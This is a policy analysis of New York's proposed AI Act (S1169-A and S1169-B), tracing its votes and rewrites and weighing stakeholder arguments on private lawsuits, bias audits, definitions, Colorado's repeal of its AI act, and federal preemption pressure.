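The Senate passed S1169-A by 51 votes to 8 on June 12, 2025, and S1169-B by 48 to 13 on June 3, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Relates to the development and use of certain artificial intelligence systems*. Some Republicans, including Robert Ortt, voted for both versions. The second version was easier on companies in several respects, but five more senators voted against it than against the first. The tallies do not show why, and the Senate's membership had changed between the votes.

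The Assembly had little time to act after the first Senate vote. Its session was due to end on June 17, as EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, noted the day after the vote. The bill went to the Assembly's Ways and Means Committee, which handles bills with fiscal effects, and stayed there until it died in the Assembly on January 7, 2026, and returned to the Senate.

Gonzalez and Solages promoted the bill again in May 2026, during four days of events at the Capitol. The New York State Senate's *NYS Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblymembers Steve Otis and Michaelle Solages* (2026) reports that Gonzalez and Solages began the week by presenting to the legislature's Black, Puerto Rican, Hispanic and Asian caucus. S1169-B appeared two weeks later.

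The New York State Senate's copy of Solages's bill, A8884-A, contains the same provisions as the rewritten Senate bill, S1169-B, and lists 22 sponsors in the 150-member Assembly, including Republican Mike Reilly. The Assembly had a matching bill in both years, so differences in wording do not explain why it held no vote. In 2026 that bill was in the Science and Technology Committee. The Senate's bill has not moved since it reached the Assembly on June 3.

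The Assembly did pass other AI legislation that month. City & State's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026) describes a fairly wide range of AI bills that lawmakers approved near the end of the session. One was Gonzalez's bill on chatbots for minors, which Hochul signed in October 2026. According to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*, it keeps minors away from features that simulate emotional relationships or promote self-harm. In November, Hochul vetoed Gonzalez's milder bill requiring generative AI systems to warn users that their answers may be inaccurate.

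The AI Consumer Protection Act made no progress. The Senate version, S1962, has been in Gonzalez's Internet and Technology Committee since January 2025, and BillTrack50's *NY S01962* shows only a routine referral back to that committee in January 2026. The Assembly version, A768, has been in the Consumer Affairs and Protection Committee for the same period without a floor vote, according to PolicyRisk's *Enacts the "New York artificial intelligence consumer protection act"*.

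Both bills will lapse on December 31, 2026. If lawmakers reintroduce them in 2027, A768 may need a new sponsor, because Bores ran for Congress in 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reported.

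## Supporters, opponents and the evidence on their disputes

Labor unions, civil-rights groups and consumer advocates support the New York AI Act, while business associations and technology trade groups oppose it. Most of their arguments concern S1169-A, the first rewrite, which still let people sue over most violations and opt out of automated decisions. The January 2026 hearing and the Business Council's April 2026 memo predate S1169-B, the second rewrite.

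### The supporters

Gonzalez argued for private lawsuits in early 2025, when only the original S1169 existed. In Pluribus News' *Q&A*, she said that anyone who suffered wrongful discrimination or significant harm from an AI tool should be able to sue the company. She wanted to "shift power away from companies". Asked whether this right was negotiable, she replied, "I certainly am going to fight to keep private right of action". She removed the express right in May 2026.

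The interviewer also asked about strict liability, and Gonzalez said her bill was about accountability, impact assessments and regular audits. That description was incomplete, because the original S1169 also imposed strict liability.

EPIC, a privacy group, published its *New York Artificial Intelligence Act (S1169A) Memo of Support* (2025) the day before the first Senate vote. It called the bill a "measured first step" and cited research and journalism on mortgage algorithms, tenant background checks and health insurance denials. Its counsel Kara Williams testified in support of the same version at the hearing on January 15, 2026. In a summary of her testimony, EPIC (2026) singled out the private right of action as important.

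*Hearing Report* (Gonzalez, 2026) summarizes the testimony of all 20 witnesses. By her account, 13 supported the bill or its principles, six criticized it, and Zillow's witness took no position. Her committee invited the witnesses, so these numbers do not measure wider opinion.

The unions were mainly worried about surveillance and job losses. Mia McDonald of the Communications Workers of America said that employers track broadband technicians by GPS and may discipline them for detours, including bathroom stops. She wanted employers to notify unions about new AI tools. Odetty Tineo of DC 37, which represents 150,000 workers in New York City, wanted employers to bargain with unions before using AI in high-risk employment settings. S1169-B requires human review of hiring, firing, pay and promotion decisions, which meets part of Tineo's demand for human oversight, but it does not require employers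 to notify unions or bargain with them.

### The opponents

In *S.1169-A (Gonzalez) / A.8884 (Solages)* (2026), the Business Council of New York State, an employers' group, opposed the private right of action, the audits and the definitions. At the hearing, similar arguments came from the technology groups Tech:NYC and TechNet, the Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), and the Partnership for New York City, which represents large companies and investors.

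The Business Software Alliance took a more moderate position. Its policy director, Meghan Pensyl, told the committee that developers and deployers should have to assess the impact of high-risk systems and run risk management programs. She opposed outside audits and wanted only the attorney general to enforce the law. Her position is closer to Gonzalez's other bill, the AI Consumer Protection Act (S1962), than to any version of S1169.

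### Existing discrimination law

The Business Council argued that discrimination law already covers AI. It quoted testimony from the attorney general's office that the office monitors companies' use of language models in employment, housing, health care and education. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, urged lawmakers to address only clearly defined gaps. Tech:NYC and the Partnership wanted the attorney general to look for those gaps first.

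Supporters replied that people cannot use their rights if they do not know that software was used to judge them. Rahnold Thomas of the NAACP's New York State Conference described an AI system used by a workforce program for low-income communities. After the system learned that some applicants had been late to work, it began favoring people who lived near the office and screened out residents of Queens and the Bronx, who would have seen only a rejection.

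A law can apply to AI and still be hard for a rejected applicant to use, so the attorney general's testimony does not answer this point. But some supporters understated what existing law covers. Thomas argued that it misses unintentional discrimination, and Gonzalez repeated in her conclusion that it requires proof of intent. Governor Hochul had signed the disparate-impact amendments four weeks before the hearing, so a rejected applicant in Thomas's example could sue without proving intent if she found out about the filter.

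The case for a new law is stronger on ordinary errors, which the Human Rights Law does not cover. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College, described a hospital patient who lost her opioid prescription after a database flagged her as an addiction risk. The database had mixed her records with her dog's. S1169-B would require notice, human review and an appeal in such cases.

Senator Gustavo Rivera asked whether companies had argued in court that discrimination law does not cover their AI tools, and Tech:NYC's witness did not know. Workday, which sells hiring software, had argued that it was neither an employer nor an employment agency under federal law. Derek Mobley, a rejected applicant, sued the company in 2023, and a federal judge in California let his case proceed in 2024 on the theory that Workday acted as its customers' agent. That early ruling did not decide whether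 Workday discriminated, and New York's statute is worded differently. The ruling still shows that existing law can apply to a developer, although settling the question takes years.

Some of the supporters' examples are weaker than they sound. Gonzalez's report presents a 90 percent error rate for a UnitedHealthcare algorithm as fact, but Pluribus News noted that the figure was an allegation in a class action lawsuit.

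Tech:NYC proposed instead that the state fund the attorney general to test hiring and lending systems with fictitious applicants, as fair-housing groups test landlords. This would avoid relying on victims to discover discrimination. But pairs of applicants who differed only in race would not have exposed the distance filter in Thomas's example; their addresses would also have had to differ.

### Private lawsuits

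The Business Council predicted a "litigation frenzy" in which small companies would settle weak claims because they could not afford a trial. It cited two sisters who own a Dairy Queen on Long Island and faced a $6 million suit for paying workers every two weeks instead of weekly. They settled for $450,000, of which $305,000 went to lawyers and fees, and each former worker received less than $200. Tech:NYC compared S1169-A to Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which has produced many class actions.

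Both comparisons involve laws that allow large damages without a matching financial loss. The Illinois act sets damages of $1,000 or $5,000 per violation, and New York courts had let workers claim damages equal to any wages paid late. S1169-A offered compensation for actual harm instead.

Pena (2026) made a stronger argument in *Partnership Testimony on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Consequential Decisions*, objecting that companies would have had to rebut the presumption against defendants before the parties had exchanged evidence. The Business Council called the presumption "guilty until proven innocent", although it would not have applied at trial. Pena was right that it would have increased the pressure to settle, because it would have helped weak claims survive as well as strong ones.

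Supporters considered this help necessary because companies hold the evidence. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (STOP), a privacy group, endorsed both the private suits and the shift in the burden of proof. Other states' AI bills had generally left out private suits, so there was little direct evidence on whether such suits would deter discrimination.

S1169-B dropped the express private right of action and limited the presumption to the attorney general's cases, which met most of the opponents' demands on this issue. It probably still allows some suits under the Human Rights Law.

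### Audits and their cost

Opponents argued that there were too few qualified auditors and no agreed standard for passing an audit. Danny Manimbo of the auditing firm Schellman replied that accredited firms already certify companies under ISO 42001. He estimated the cost at $20,000 to $50,000 in the first year and about $20,000 in each of the next two, or roughly $60,000 to $90,000 over three years. Gonzalez called that reasonable for companies whose systems materially affect people's lives, but the Business Council later called it unreasonable for small businesses.

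Manimbo's firm sells these audits, and his price does not cover a bias test of a particular hiring tool. Corinne Worthington of STOP supported the bill but shared the opponents' doubts about standards. She said auditors cannot use the federal government's AI risk framework to decide whether an algorithm passes, and she wanted New York to write its own standard. Assemblymember Steve Otis, who chairs the committee that received the Assembly bill in 2026, asked several witnesses whether auditors could detect bias and keep up with the technology.

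New York City has tried mandatory audits on a smaller scale. Since July 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices from 13 (about 3 percent).

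The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, and outsiders cannot tell an employer with no covered tool from one that ignores the law. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, but employers with worse results may have avoided publishing them.

In December 2025, the State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied on complaints but had received only two. When the auditors made test calls about automated hiring tools to the city's 311 line, operators failed to direct three-quarters of the calls to the department.

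Alex Alonso of SHRM told the Senate committee that unclear definitions in Local Law 144 had led some employers to do more than the law required and others to delay using automated tools. The low publication rate gives little sign of widespread overcompliance. It could partly reflect delayed adoption, but Wright and colleagues' data are not enough to distinguish delay from evasion.

Compared with the city's audits, S1169's would help enforcement in some ways and hurt it in others. Companies would have to file them with the state, which would give officials a list of covered companies, though it would omit those that wrongly considered themselves exempt. The bill would also cover developers and many decisions outside employment. But the city requires auditors to compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, while auditors under both rewrites would mainly check whether the company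 took reasonable care.

S1169-B accepts ISO 42001 audits, as Manimbo had suggested. It also has a 1 percent exception that allows in-house audits, which at his first-year prices would help companies worth less than $2 million to $5 million. The Business Council's complaint about the limited choice of auditors still applies, because the bill still bars firms that have recently worked for the company. Read literally, that rule could prevent an ISO 42001 auditor from returning for the next annual review.

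### How broad the definitions are

Pena objected that S1169-A covered any factor "capable of altering" a consequential decision, even if a person made the final choice. His examples were software that sorts customer-service requests and software that flags fraud. The Business Council feared that the bill would cover many ordinary business programs.

The fraud example is good because a bank that closes an account after a warning from its software is probably making a consequential decision about financial services. Sorting customer requests would usually fall outside the bill unless it affected access to a listed service or someone's rights, safety or welfare. The Business Council exaggerated when it suggested that every business using AI for marketing or efficiency would need an audit, because the audit requirement applies to high-risk systems.

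Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, considered S1169-A suitably narrow and said developers could avoid its duties by barring high-risk uses. If the bill were narrower and covered only decisions made entirely by software, an employer could avoid it by having a recruiter approve every ranking. Local Law 144 is narrower than S1169 and generally covers a tool only if its output outweighs every other factor or overrides human judgment.

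S1169-B keeps the disputed wording and removes the exemption that Hall praised, so it does little to satisfy opponents on this point. Tech:NYC had also complained that companies must file a new report after every "substantial change" to a system. S1169-B limits that term to significant and material changes and gives companies six months to report them, but a developer that often retrains its model could still struggle to decide which updates count.

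Hospitals won clearer concessions. Erin Dupree of the Greater New York Hospital Association criticized the five-day notice rule and described how AI helps detect cancer in mammograms. S1169-B shortens the notice period and exempts radiology. The exemption has a drawback, because Gonzalez had cited research finding that radiology models can infer a patient's race and perform worse for patients with darker skin.

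Dupree also wanted qualified clinicians to make every insurance denial and document their review. S1169-B would require human review of those decisions, but the reviewer would not have to be a clinician.

### Colorado's retreat

At the hearing, Chris Gilrein of TechNet warned New York against following Colorado, whose 2024 AI Act had yet to take effect. Lawmakers there had already postponed the start from February to June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the act in federal court, and a judge temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). According to Lowenstein Sandler, Colorado's attorney general also confirmed he would not enforce the act that summer.

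Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's 2024 act on May 14, so the original will never take effect, as Morrison Foerster (2026) noted. The new law keeps disclosure and recordkeeping rules but drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

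Gonzalez published S1169-B two weeks later with the duty that Colorado had just abandoned. Her other bill, S1962, still copies much of the old Colorado act. The repeal weakens the argument that New York would be joining an established state model, and companies could no longer prepare for nearly the same rules in both states. But it doesn't show whether a duty of care reduces discrimination or what compliance costs, because no company had to follow the 2024 act.

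Holland & Knight (2026) reported that Colorado's new law voids contract clauses that make one company pay for another's discriminatory use of automated decision-making technology. New York might consider the same protection. S1169-B has no express rule on such clauses, and STOP had asked for clearer shared liability between developers and deployers in New York.

### Federal pressure

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order criticized Colorado's algorithmic discrimination rules by name, saying they could force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. It also targeted disclosure requirements that might violate the First Amendment.

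New York's bill would be an obvious target because it combines a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination with mandatory reports. The administration's theory fits some cases better than others. If a hiring tool accurately predicts which applicants a biased manager would have hired, changing it to select good workers does not make its results false. A lender would have a stronger complaint if it had to change an accurate prediction of repayment.

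An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Overriding New York's bill would require an act of Congress, a valid federal rule or a court ruling that the bill conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The Morristown Minute reported that a coalition of 36 attorneys general, including New York's, later urged Congress not to ban state AI protections.

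The threat could still discourage lawmakers from passing a bill that the state would have to defend in court. A clause in S1169-B would keep the rest of the law in force if a court struck down one part, so the notice and human review rules could survive the loss of the duty of care. The Human Rights Law is also less exposed to an order aimed at AI laws, because it applies to discrimination whether or not software is involved.
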